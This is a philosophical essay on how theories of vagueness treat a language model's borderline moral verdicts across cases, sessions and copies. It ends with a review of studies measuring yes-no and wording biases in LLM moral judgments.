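If we apply Williams's rule to each verdict separately, it allows both, since each is true on at least one sharpening. If we apply it to the two verdicts as a single answer, it forbids "yes at 40 and no at 60" but allows "no at 40 and yes at 60", which is true when the threshold is 50.

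People may disagree about whether 20 is an admissible threshold, and "admissible" is probably vague too, so it is hard to say exactly which cases are borderline. But the reversed pair is false wherever the threshold is.

A model that gives the reversed pair would also do at least as well by swapping its two answers. If the threshold is 40 or lower, or above 60, one verdict is false whether or not the model swaps them. If the threshold is from 41 to 60, swapping replaces two false verdicts with two true ones. This argument does not depend on how likely each threshold is. Bales's more modest repair to Williams's rule excludes options for the same reason.

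### How the theories judge the pair

For an epistemicist, at least one verdict in a reversed pair is false, and both are false if the hidden line is between 41 and 60.

A gap theorist says that neither verdict is true or false on its own, but that their conjunction is false because it is false on every sharpening. This may seem strange, since neither part of the conjunction is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a matching oddity for "or", in which supervaluationists accept that a pile either is or is not a heap, even when neither half of that sentence is true.

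The glut view gives weaker grounds for rejecting the pair. On that view, "yes at 40" and "no at 60" are both true, but no sharpening makes their conjunction true, so the glut theorist has to deny that two true sentences always make a true conjunction. But a model usually gives the two verdicts in separate answers, without joining them with "and". A glut theorist who requires only that each answer be true cannot fault either one, and can object to the pair only by judging the answers together.

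Degree theorists disagree about how true the reversed pair is. Some define a sentence's degree of truth as the share of sharpenings on which it holds, which makes the pair true to degree 0. Many instead give a conjunction the degree of its less true part. With the three sharpenings above, "yes at 40" and "no at 60" are each true to degree 1/3, so the pair is also true to degree 1/3.

Fine objects that no rule of this kind can be right. Suppose "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both true to degree 0.5. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" adds nothing to "the blob is pink", so it should also get 0.5. A rule that uses only the degrees of the parts must then give 0.5 to "the blob is pink and the blob is red", which is false and should get 0. A stricter rule, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, correctly gives that sentence 0, but it also gives 0 to "the blob is pink and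 the blob is pink". In the running example, such rules cannot distinguish a model that contradicts itself at 40 and 60 from one that answers "yes" to 40 twice.

The objection does not require supervaluationism. This matters because Fine has since proposed a different approach to vagueness that concerns whole ranges of cases.

One reply is to give up the intuition that the conjunction is plainly false. Oms (2010) describes a conflict between this intuition and the idea that a compound sentence's truth value depends only on the values of its parts, and names Jamie Tappenden as a philosopher who favors the second. A degree theorist who agrees with Tappenden can still express the connection with a conditional. In a standard version of degree theory, a conditional is wholly true whenever its second half is at least as true as its first. In "If 40 lives are enough, 60 are enough", the first half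 is true to degree 1/3 and the second to degree 2/3, so the conditional is wholly true. The philosopher Wang likewise argues that a three-valued theory with suitable conditionals can accommodate penumbral connections.

But this conditional is true because its consequent is at least as true as its antecedent, not because the two claims are connected. "If killing one to save 40 is permissible, then the blob is pink" has an antecedent true to degree 1/3 and a consequent true to degree 1/2, so it is wholly true as well, though the blob has nothing to do with the killing.

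A better reply is to accept Fine's point about conjunctions but keep degrees of truth, by no longer calculating the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has a degree theory of this kind, which keeps classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Igor Douven and Lieven Decock to treat its degrees as having the structure of probabilities. A threshold cannot be both at most 40 and above 60, so the conjunction of those two claims gets degree 0.

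The dispute makes little difference to what a model should answer. Even under the rule that scores a pair by its less true part, the reversed pair scores 1/3 and the swapped pair scores 2/3. The swapped pair never scores lower than the reversed pair, because "yes" becomes truer as the number of lives rises.

### One curve, two ways of answering

A model's response curve can rise smoothly while many of its runs contain reversed pairs. Suppose that in each run a model judges five cases, in which the killing saves 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 people. Over many runs, it answers yes 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. These rates are close to a logistic curve centred on 50 people with a width of 7.

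The model might draw each verdict independently, as it would if someone asked about each number in a new session. The chance of "yes at 40 and no at 60" is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Any other smaller and larger number can form a reversed pair too. To find the average number of reversed pairs per run, multiply the chance of a yes at each number by the expected count of noes at the larger numbers, and add the results:

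0.05 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.05) + 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.39

Some runs contain several reversed pairs, so the share of runs with at least one is lower than 39 percent. Five yes-or-no verdicts can form 32 patterns, and only six contain no reversal: yes throughout, no throughout, and the four with a single change from no to yes. Under independent draws, these six patterns account for 73 percent of runs, and the other 27 percent contain a reversal.

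Alternatively, the model might draw one threshold at the start of each run and apply it to all five cases. Suppose the threshold is at 30 or below in 5 percent of runs, from 31 to 40 in 15 percent, from 41 to 50 in 30 percent, from 51 to 60 in 30 percent, from 61 to 70 in 15 percent, and above 70 in 5 percent. The verdict at 40 is yes whenever the threshold is 40 or lower, which happens in 5 + 15 = 20 percent of runs, as before. The other four rates also match, but no run contains a reversal.

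| Pattern in one run | Independent draws | One threshold per run |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all five | 0.4% | 5% |
| Changes to yes at 40 | 7.2% | 15% |
| Changes to yes at 50 | 28.9% | 30% |
| Changes to yes at 60 | 28.9% | 30% |
| Changes to yes at 70 | 7.2% | 15% |
| No to all five | 0.4% | 5% |
| At least one reversal | 27.0% | 0% |

A finer series widens the difference between independent draws and a single threshold per run. If the model judged every whole number from 30 to 70 on the same logistic curve, independent draws would produce a reversal in nearly every run and an average of almost six reversals between neighbouring numbers per run, while a single threshold per run would still produce none.

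So a smooth response curve does not show that a model's verdicts cohere. The five rates above could occur with the reversed pair at 40 and 60 appearing in no runs or in as many as 20 percent of them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports monotonicity scores calculated from rates averaged over runs. Each trial contained a single decision, so no trial had two verdicts to compare. Both ways of answering would get a perfect monotonicity score of 1 and the same decisiveness score, 0.47. High scores therefore do not show whether a model that judged all five levels in one run would keep to one threshold.

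A model that uses one threshold within each run can reverse itself between runs. If it draws a threshold of 38 in one run and 65 in the next, it can say yes to 40 in the first and no to 60 in the second, and this combination still comes up 4 percent of the time. Only a model that uses the same threshold in every run avoids such reversals, and its curve is a sudden step. A shift in context between sessions might excuse some of them, but a random draw is not itself a shift in context.

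*Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013) compares similar patterns in human choices. Alpha, who cares only about himself, faces the same kind of cabinet as Alice in Bales's example, and Omega is the person who comes out. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up a smaller sum now, perhaps $100. Williams imagines wiping Alpha's memory and repeating the offer many times with different prizes, much as a researcher might question a model in a series of new sessions.

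Alpha might have a threshold, always rejecting prizes below it and always accepting prizes above it. Williams argues that this pattern suits a theory of degrees of truth. Someone who keeps classical logic, and thinks that what matters in survival is whether Omega is really Alpha, should instead expect Alpha to be inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same offer. If Alpha's chance of accepting rises smoothly with the prize, he will sometimes accept $3,000 on one occasion and reject $5,000 on another. A theory that permits inconstancy about each offer therefore needs a further constraint to prevent such reversals between offers.

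### When a larger number changes the case

The argument against the reversed pair assumes monotonicity, meaning that every admissible sharpening has a single threshold. This holds only if the cases differ in nothing but the number saved, and a question that states a larger number can also change something else.

People may find it harder to believe that an action will save many lives than that it will save a few. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. Even when told that an action in a moral dilemma would have a particular result, people substituted their own estimates of what would happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

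Suppose someone thinks the killing has a 90 percent chance of saving 40 people but only a 50 percent chance of saving 60. The expected number saved is 36 in the first case and 30 in the second, so with a threshold of 33 expected lives, they can coherently say yes at 40 and no at 60. This reversal requires their probability estimate to fall by more than a third between the two cases. That seems unlikely if the method of rescue is the same and the numbers are close, but more likely in a series that runs from five people to a billion. The finding also does not show that people's estimates fall as the number rises. If the question says that the rescue is certain, someone who answers as if it had a 50 percent chance has failed to judge the case they were given, even if their verdicts are coherent.

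Changing the number can also change the kind of act being judged. In the smart-home dilemma from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, recommending the upgrade is plausibly helpful when it costs very little, and harms the customer when it takes half of her pension. The researchers point out that the act changes from good to bad as the price rises, which did not happen in their other two dilemmas. The right response is to change the verdict once, from yes to no. This would not justify the renewed rise in GPT-5.4's recommendations at the highest price, because the act does not become helpful again.

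Some quantities justify changing the verdict twice. A small dose of a medicine may do nothing, a larger one may cure the patient, and a still larger one may kill. The right answers to "Is it right to give this dose?" are then no, yes and no. In the running example, someone might think that a doctor may decide alone to kill one person to save 40, but that only a government may make such a decision when a whole city is in danger. This person can say yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one because the number affects who may decide. To exclude this, a tester has to keep the agent and the setting the same throughout.

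The direction of change also matters, but the researchers' score treats a steady fall as favourably as a steady rise, because they chose which action to count in each dilemma for ease of measurement, not because it was better. In the running example, a model that approved killing one to save five, but became steadily less willing as the number saved rose to a billion, would also score 1.

A series has to keep the number of people killed constant as well. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, distinguish two kinds of threshold deontology:

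R = lives saved / lives ended

D = lives saved − lives ended

One threshold theory permits killing if the ratio of lives saved to lives taken is high enough, and another if the difference between them is large enough. Killing one to save ten gives a ratio of 10 and a difference of 9. Killing ten to save 50 gives a ratio of 5 and a difference of 40. A ratio threshold of 8 therefore permits only the first killing, while a difference threshold of 20 permits only the second. Neither set of verdicts is a reversal, because the theories disagree about which case has the stronger justification, and each permits the one it ranks higher.

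Colours raise the same difficulty. When two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. Monotonicity applies only where the cases have an agreed order. In the running example, one person dies and n people are saved in each case, so the ratio is n and the difference is n − 1. Both rise with every additional person saved, so the two theories agree that saving 60 lives is a stronger justification than saving 40. In the 2023 studies, people's judgments followed the ratio more closely than the difference and were consistent with a threshold.

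### Does any moral theory reject the principle?

Some theories hold that a larger number makes no difference when all else is equal, which is consistent with monotonicity. *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* quotes the philosopher John Taurek, who "cannot see how or why the mere addition of numbers should change anything" when someone must choose between helping one person and helping many. Taurek would leave the choice to chance. A person who followed this advice might toss a coin and help a group of 40, then toss it again and leave a group of 60 without help. The person's actions would differ, but the verdict that helping the group is permissible would be the same both times.

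Limited aggregation comes closer to a real exception. On these views, many smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingers can. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* discusses an objection by Joe Horton that begins with a choice between two groups. Group A contains one person who will die without help, and group B contains a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers are not relevant to a death, so we should help group A.

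Now a hundred people who will each lose a limb join group A, and five such people join group B. Suppose that four lost limbs exactly match a death and two lost fingers match a lost limb. On some limited views, we compare the strongest claims first. The five lost limbs in group B outweigh the death in group A, and the thousand lost fingers in group B then outweigh the hundred lost limbs in group A. So on these views we should switch to group B, although group A has gained twenty times as many people who will lose a limb.

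Hart calls this result devastating. It violates what he calls the Principle of Net Addition, whose formulation he takes from Aart van Gils and Patrick Tomlin. Under this principle, if both groups gain claims of equal strength, the group that gains more of them cannot become the less choice-worthy of the two as a result. Hart rejects the versions of limited aggregation that violate the principle and keeps the others.

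Even the versions that Hart keeps have a related surprising implication. Considered separately, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if we have to choose between helping both winning groups and helping both losing groups, Hart thinks that we should help the losing groups. The presence of someone who will die changes which of the other claims are relevant. Similarly, a football team can lose even if each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position, because a player's value to a team depends on who the other players are.

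These interactions arise only when the harms differ in strength. Everyone in the running example faces death, including the person who would be killed, so every claim is relevant to every other, and a limited aggregationist has no reason to think that adding people weakens the case. The result could differ if the series added people who would lose fingers, because their claims might count in some comparisons and not in others.

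A pessimist who thinks that continued life is bad for people would also say no as the number rises. But the pessimist denies that saving more lives is a larger benefit, and so can still accept that larger benefits justify whatever smaller ones do. Someone who defends answering yes at 40 and no at 60 must either deny that the additional 20 lives are a benefit or find another difference between the cases, and the vagueness of "permissible" provides no grounds for doing either.

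## Does one borderline verdict bind the next?

Nobody can defend "yes at 40, no at 60" as a single answer. But models, like people, usually give their verdicts one at a time. If a model was free to say either yes or no at 40, is it still free to say either at 60 after answering at 40? In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams works out how someone should make a series of choices that all depend on the same unsettled question.

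### Alpha's investment

Alpha, who is selfish, must decide whether to take the broker's deal and give up about $100 to enrich Omega, the person who comes out of the cabinet. Williams assigns a value of −100 to Alpha's life up to that point, +100 to any years he has afterwards, +100 to the broker's money if Alpha receives it, and +10 to a last party, which he can afford only if he keeps his $100.

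| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the cabinet had a 50 percent chance of destroying Alpha, he could average across each row. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But in this case Alpha has no probabilities to average with. Even if he knows where every particle will end up, nothing determines which column he is in.

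If the broker repeats the offer many times, to duplicates of Alpha or to Alpha with his memory wiped, there are four main patterns:

- Alpha always accepts, whatever the prize.
- Alpha always rejects, whatever the prize.
- Alpha has a fixed threshold, and accepts only prizes above it.
- Alpha is inconstant, sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting the same prize.

Williams argues for inconstancy by ruling out the other three patterns. The argument depends on two premises, which Williams states most explicitly in an earlier draft. One is that identity is what matters in survival, so a purely selfish person should care about Omega's fortunes if and only if he is Omega. The other is that indeterminacy gives us no reason to revise classical logic and semantics, on which every claim is either true or false.

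If Alpha always rejects the offer, he gives Omega's interests no weight, which is right only if he is not Omega. The supposedly indeterminate case then becomes one in which he does not survive. If he always accepts, it becomes one in which he does. A fixed threshold would suit a theory of degrees of truth, but the second premise rules that theory out. The only option left is for Alpha to be inconstant, accepting the offer sometimes and rejecting it at other times.

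The argument's weak point is the step from Alpha always rejecting to Alpha not being Omega. Alpha might reject every time because he has picked one answer to an unsettled question and stuck to it, which doesn't show that the question had an answer all along. The argument is also specific to personal identity. Williams thinks that indeterminacy calls for different attitudes in different subjects, and he presents the argument as only one possible route to inconstancy. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a model should vary its verdict on killing one person to save 400. The rest of the theory concerns whether such variation could be rational.

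### Caprice and Randomize

Williams takes his first rule, Caprice, from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. It permits an act if and only if the act is best on at least one sharpening. For a single choice between killing and refusing at 400, it agrees with the rule that allows either. Caprice lets Alpha be inconstant but doesn't require it. He could act on the same sharpening every time, or act as if he were Omega only when the prize is above $5,000, which would produce a threshold.

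The second rule, Randomize, does require inconstancy. Alpha must choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Williams also treats affirming or denying a sentence as an act, worth +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect, so the rule covers verdicts too. With the 1,000 sharpenings imagined earlier, whose thresholds run from 101 to 1,100, a speaker who followed Randomize would approve of killing one to save 400 in 30 percent of trials, and of killing one to save 900 in 80 percent.

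The same speaker would almost always reject any given line. For example, "Killing one to save 412 is wrong, but killing one to save 413 is permissible" is true on only one sharpening in 1,000, so the speaker would deny it 99.9 percent of the time. The speaker would deny every other line just as often, but would never deny all the lines at once.

Choosing at random differs from tossing a coin. Someone with two equally good cupcakes can just take one, without deciding to toss a coin. Suppose Alpha could toss a fair coin to decide between investing and rejecting, and would get a bonus worth 1 for doing so. If he is Omega, the toss is worth (100 + 10)/2 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he would get by investing. If he is not, it is worth (−100 − 90)/2 + 1 = −94, worse than the −90 he would get by rejecting. The toss is not best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it, even though choosing at random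 would lead to investing and rejecting equally often.

Williams finds this result puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong. The result is awkward for moral cases, where a coin toss can assure the people affected that the choice was impartial. The rule also excludes compromises. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give an excellent, expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive, or no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead, but not a mediocre, cheap treatment.

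### When the broker comes back

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the payment to Omega. The refund would pay for a mediocre party worth +5. Accepting leaves Alpha with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not, while refusing leaves him with +100 or −100. Each option is best on one sharpening, so Caprice permits both. But if Alpha had rejected the original offer, he would have had +10 or −90. By investing and then cancelling, he ends up 5 worse off whether or not he is Omega. If he flipped a fair coin both times, he would do this a quarter of the time.

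To fix this, Williams applies the rules to whole courses of action. A course of action is permissible only if it is best on a single sharpening from start to finish. Since nobody can plan for every choice they will face, Williams adds a scoreboard, adapted from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's theory of conversation. The scoreboard starts with all the sharpenings. Each act removes the sharpenings on which it is forbidden, and the next act must be best on one of those that remain.

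In the running example, a model that says yes at 400 keeps only the 300 sharpenings with thresholds from 101 to 400. From then on it must say yes at 400 and at every larger number. If someone asks about 300, 200 of the remaining 300 sharpenings favour yes, so under Randomize the chance of a yes is 67 percent. A model that says no at 400 must also say no at 300. Overall, the chance of a yes at 300 is

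0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.2

which is what it would have been if nobody had asked about 400. In effect, the model draws one threshold per session, so it never produces an order reversal within one.

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, applies the same idea to moral choices. In the paper's example, a woman called Alpha can take a holiday now if Omega does hard labour later. This is a good bargain if Alpha is Omega, but repugnant if she is not. Alpha must then choose whether Omega or another person, Beta, will work for goods that Alpha receives. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta and for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she must give the work to Omega, and if she is not, she should give it to Beta as the lesser evil. If she takes the holiday and then chooses Beta, she treats Omega as herself when that suits her and as a stranger when it doesn't. The holiday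 is permissible only on a sharpening where Alpha is Omega, and choosing Beta only on one where she is not, so no sharpening permits both.

Ruth Chang has a similar argument about options that are hard to compare. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and B is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than either. Someone who picks B over A+, and later picks A over B, ends up with A when they could have had A+.

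Chang's argument and the broker's second offer both rely on a pointless loss, and an order reversal can cause one. Suppose someone kills one person to save 40, and later refuses to kill one to save 60. In total, 61 people die. If they had refused in the first case and killed in the second, 41 would have died.

Changing the verdict on the same case does not cause such a pointless loss. Suppose someone kills one person to save 400 and later refuses in an identical case. Killing both times would have been better if the threshold is 400 or lower, and refusing both times would have been better if it is higher, so no alternative is better on every sharpening. If killing is mandatory whenever it is permissible, Williams's rule forbids this sequence too, because it isn't best on any sharpening. But the need to avoid pointless losses doesn't justify forbidding it.

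### Elga's puzzle

The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with this way of choosing step by step. Suppose Alpha has a third option of taking a few extra dollars, worth 1, and making the same choice in five minutes. Delaying seems obviously right, since he gains money and keeps both original options.

But Alpha knows that he will later choose at random, with even chances. Delaying is therefore worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he is not, the same as tossing the coin, so the rule forbids it. Yet on each sharpening, the best whole course of action starts with a delay. Alpha does best to delay and then invest if he is Omega (+101), and to delay and then reject if he is not (−89). The step-by-step rule thus forbids the first step of every course of action that the original rule permits.

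Williams considers several replies and regards two as stable. The first treats the scoreboard as bookkeeping. Each sharpening comes with a complete plan for every choice Alpha might face, and Alpha must always do what at least one of the remaining plans prescribes. All the plans begin with delaying, so he delays. The scoreboard keeps his actions consistent without changing his beliefs, so he remains uncertain whether he is Omega. The drawback is that we can no longer explain his choice in the usual way, by his current beliefs, desires and options.

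On the second reply, acting on a borderline question involves making up one's mind about it. Alpha assumes he will act rationally after the delay, and delaying is now best on both sharpenings. On the sharpening where he is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so he is certain he will invest, and delaying is worth +101. On the other, he is certain he will reject, and delaying is worth −89.

To regard his past choices as rational too, Alpha must give up any sharpening on which they were irrational. So once he has invested, he believes that he is Omega. This preserves ordinary reasoning at each step, but Williams accepts that the new belief is arbitrary. Alpha must also be certain, on each sharpening, that he will make a particular future choice, even though he knows its chance is only 50 percent.

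If Alpha invests because a coin came up heads, he hasn't made up his mind about whether he is Omega, so he has no grounds to remove any sharpenings and no clear reason to turn down the broker's second offer.

### Does only the present matter?

The philosopher Sarah Moss denies that past choices bind in this way. She holds that what it is rational to do now depends on the agent's present state of mind, and that past choices matter only through their effects on that state. Her rule Liberal permits any act that is best on some sharpening, whatever the agent has done before, so Alpha may invest and then accept the refund. In related work on imprecise degrees of belief, Moss draws an analogy with moral dilemmas. She says a person's decision depends on which precise degree of belief they identify with, and their imprecise state leaves open which one that is.

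Cases of memory loss make this view attractive. Suppose Alpha invests, forgets doing so, and finds the contract in his pocket. His twin finds an identical contract in his own pocket, but a relative signed it for him. The two men have the same beliefs, desires and options. It would be strange if the twin could cancel his contract but Alpha could not cancel his because of a decision he cannot remember.

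The obvious objection to Liberal is that it permits pointless losses, including the 20 deaths in the order reversal. A defender can reply that people sometimes change their minds, and that a past decision is not enough reason to do something they now reject. Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, would not be irrational if he stayed for a month and then left, even though he would have served longer by leaving at once. This reply is less convincing if someone changes sides every few minutes for no reason. Such a person hardly seems to have a view to change, but a rule that applies only to one moment at a time gives no grounds for criticising the pattern.

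### The forced march

In a forced march, a speaker must judge every case in turn. Someone who starts at 101 lives and is still saying no at 1,099 must say yes at 1,100. There has to be a first yes somewhere, and the speaker will have no good reason for putting it there.

Williams calculates what his rules predict for 99 borderline patches running from red to orange, with 100 possible cut-offs. Someone who looks at patch 91 alone has a 9 percent chance of calling it red, but the chance is 90 percent if they have just called the first 90 patches red. Those earlier answers rule out all but ten cut-offs, and patch 91 counts as red under nine of them.

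In the running example, a speaker who is asked about 400 first has a 30 percent chance of saying yes. That chance falls to 1 in 701 if the speaker has gone up the series and said no at every number from 101 to 399, and rises to 300 in 301 if the speaker has come down and said yes at every number from 1,100 to 401.

This matches the pressure people feel to repeat their last answer, but not Raffman's finding that speakers who have just switched will also change their answers to the last few cases. Williams admits a scoreboard designed to keep answers consistent has trouble accounting for her finding. He also thinks the conditional chances late in the series may be too high, although weighting the sharpenings differently would change them.

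### Taking an answer back

Shapiro's theory allows speakers to take answers back. The UConn Philosophy Department's *Vagueness in Context* (2006), a summary of Shapiro's book, describes its central idea as open texture, which means that in some borderline cases a competent speaker can give either verdict without misusing the word or getting any other fact wrong. Within a conversation, however, a speaker who has judged one case cannot competently judge an almost identical case differently.

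Sweeney, in *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance*, explains how this is supposed to get a speaker through a forced march along a series of men with gradually more hair. The speaker calls man 974 bald and then "jumps", saying that man 975 is not bald. The jump removes "man 974 is bald" from the conversation's record, along with a few of the answers before it, so the record never contains opposite verdicts on two neighbouring men.

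Shapiro and Williams disagree about whether a model that says no at 399 and then yes at 400 must repeat its no if asked about 399 again. On Williams's scoreboard it must, because the only remaining threshold is 400. On Shapiro's account it may now say yes at 399 too, because the yes at 400 has withdrawn the earlier no. Order reversals are still unacceptable on Shapiro's account, because "yes at 40" and "no at 60" cannot be on the record together. The model can say no at 60 only by giving up its yes at 40.

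Sweeney objects that the withdrawal is ad hoc. Shapiro borrows the idea of a conversational record from David Lewis. In one of Lewis's examples, people accept "France is hexagonal" and later reject "Italy is boot-shaped". The rejection raises the standard of precision, which explains why the remark about France no longer stands. Nothing comparable changes between men 974 and 975. Even if the two verdicts conflict, tolerance doesn't explain why the later one should replace the earlier one. And if the speaker is now inclined to say that man 974 is not bald, recording that verdict only moves the line to between men 973 and 974.

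It is easier to tell which of two conflicting verdicts stands when the speaker openly withdraws one. If a model retracts its earlier verdict as too strict and answers that 399 lives are enough, the user knows which verdict stands. If it only gives the opposite answer, the user can't tell whether the new verdict corrects the earlier one or was reached without regard to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another criticism of theories like Shapiro's, that they explain the forced march but not the sorites paradox itself, which is about the cases rather than what anyone says about them. This criticism matters less for the question of which verdicts a speaker may give.

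### Sessions, memory and copies

Asking a model the same question in a new session is much like repeating the offer to a duplicate of Alpha, or to Alpha after a memory wipe. The model has the same dispositions and cannot see its earlier answers, whereas an agent with lasting memory can look up verdicts from weeks ago. None of these philosophers was writing about language models, but their theories suggest the following for borderline cases:

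| Theory | Separate sessions without memory | Within one session | Agent with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Either verdict in each session | All verdicts must fit one sharpening | All verdicts must fit one sharpening across sessions |
| Moss | Either verdict in each session | Either verdict each time, but not both at once | Either verdict each time, but not both at once |
| Shapiro | Either verdict in each session | Verdicts must fit those still on the record, but the model can withdraw them | A new conversation starts a new record, unless it continues the old one |

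The entry for Williams under lasting memory depends on how his scoreboard works. If it is only bookkeeping, a written log is enough, and one copy of a model can continue the log that another copy started. If binding comes from making up one's mind, a copy that reads "yes at 400" in the log has learned another copy's decision but has not yet decided anything itself. The same question comes up within a session if a user pastes in an answer the model never gave, because the text may look exactly like a real answer even though the model did not take a side by writing it.

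The first column assumes that each session counts separately. If all the copies of a model are one agent, then on Williams's view a yes at 40 in one session and a no at 60 in another belong to a single course of action, which no sharpening permits. The comparison with Alpha's duplicates suggests that the copies are separate agents. When one duplicate invests and another rejects, neither has reversed its own decision. The duplicates also can't coordinate by checking each other's choices. Williams rejects advice that a person has no power to follow, such as telling a poor darts player to hit the bullseye. A copy with no access to other sessions cannot follow advice to match their verdicts.

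However, the copies' answers can have combined effects. If a government asks one copy about saving 40 people and another about saving 60, and follows both verdicts, the reversal causes 20 deaths whether or not the copies could see each other's answers. The developer, unlike any single copy, may be able to prevent this by training them all to use the same threshold. Even if the copies are separate agents, the developer's decisions about how they all answer form one course of action, to which Williams's rule could apply.

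Memory wipes are harder to assess, because Alpha is still the same person after one. Williams uses them only to reveal Alpha's dispositions, and does not discuss whether a choice still binds Alpha once he has forgotten it. On Moss's view, a forgotten choice is not binding. If Williams's view implies that it is, the lack of memory between sessions would not be enough to free a model from its earlier verdicts, and the case for treating sessions separately would rest on the copies being different agents.

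## How can an evaluator tell vagueness from noise and wording effects?

The rules that Williams, Moss and Shapiro propose cover only borderline cases. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks a model whether it is permissible to kill one person to save 126 others, and the model says yes half the time. This split could have any of three explanations. The model may be responding to a case that is borderline, it may be unreliable for every number, including the easy ones, or it may nearly always say yes to one phrasing of the question and no to another.

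### "No" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 1,250 people in three studies and found that most of the models leaned toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with someone whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. A model answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help. On dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers to a question and its reverse differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the four models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

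The bias probably comes from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but the version before that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The bias also appears outside moral questions and in other languages. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lean toward "no" across several tasks in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

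In a borderline case, though, answering no to both questions isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks nothing settles what the person on the call should do might reject both "you should leave" and "you should stay". So when a model answers no to both, an evaluator has to work out whether it is declining to take a side or just favouring the word "no".

### Ratings before verdicts

In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) examined what the bias consists of. The study, since expanded and retitled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers ten models in 23 configurations (one model with three reasoning settings counts as three) and 1,353,104 trials. It uses twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues, on subjects such as an overloaded lifeboat, assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant.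 Each trial was a single question in a new session at temperature one.

Huang first measured each model's stance on the dilemmas without asking for a verdict. In separate sessions, the model rated how acceptable it would be to do the act with the better consequences and how acceptable it would be to do the alternative. If the act gets 7 out of 10 and the alternative gets 4, the difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The stance score, θ, is the average of twelve such differences, one for each combination of two rating scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three phrasings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and both directions of the scale. It runs from −1, complete rejection of the act, to +1, complete endorsement. A score of zero is the model's tie, where it rates the two courses equally.

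These scores were fairly stable across equivalent ways of asking. A model's score for a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, while the scores for different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the 2 points on the scale. In the median configuration, only about 10 percent of the variation between forms of the question was run-to-run noise, and the rest came from the change of form. An evaluator who repeats one wording, even a thousand times, therefore misses most of this variation.

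The same was true of yes-or-no verdicts. In the first version of the study, when Huang repeated questions word for word, the more reliable configurations gave the same answer every time to 82 to 92 percent of them. Yet on 15 to 50 percent of the dilemmas, at least two equivalent forms of the question produced opposite majority verdicts.

### A word, a position or a verdict

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer only with yes or no" has done three things at once: it has rejected the act, used the word "no" and picked the option that came last. To separate them, Huang changed three features of the question in every combination:

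- **Polarity.** "Do you approve" becomes "Do you oppose". A model that rejects the act should now answer yes.
- **Order.** "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes".
- **Label.** The model answers with a letter, a number or a sign, and the meanings of the two labels swap in half of the trials.

When the combinations are balanced, each irrelevant feature pushes the answer toward the act as often as away from it, so averaging over them leaves the model's stance. Comparing the two halves of a pair gives the size of the push.

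On a scale where −1 means answering "no" to everything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this score, and the order of the options accounted for the rest. Twenty of the 23 configurations had at least one wording effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the other three (both Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning), the largest effects were between 0.035 and 0.057.

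Replacing the words doesn't guarantee a neutral question. Oh and Demberg had already found that relabelling two options could reverse a model's choice. In Huang's data, Claude Opus 5 without reasoning leaned toward one label by 0.32 when the options were labelled A and B, but by no more than about 0.01 when they were labelled 1 and 2.

The first version of the study concluded that leading models had no general tendency toward one verdict when they answered with letters instead of words. The larger study found an exception in GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, which leaned by 0.42 toward whichever letter meant yes, whether Huang asked if it approved or if it opposed. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, that lean fell to 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero. But a lean of 0.29 toward the word "no" appeared where there had been almost none. The size and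 even the kind of wording effect therefore depend on how the tester rewords the question, so a model that passes with one set of rewordings may fail with another.

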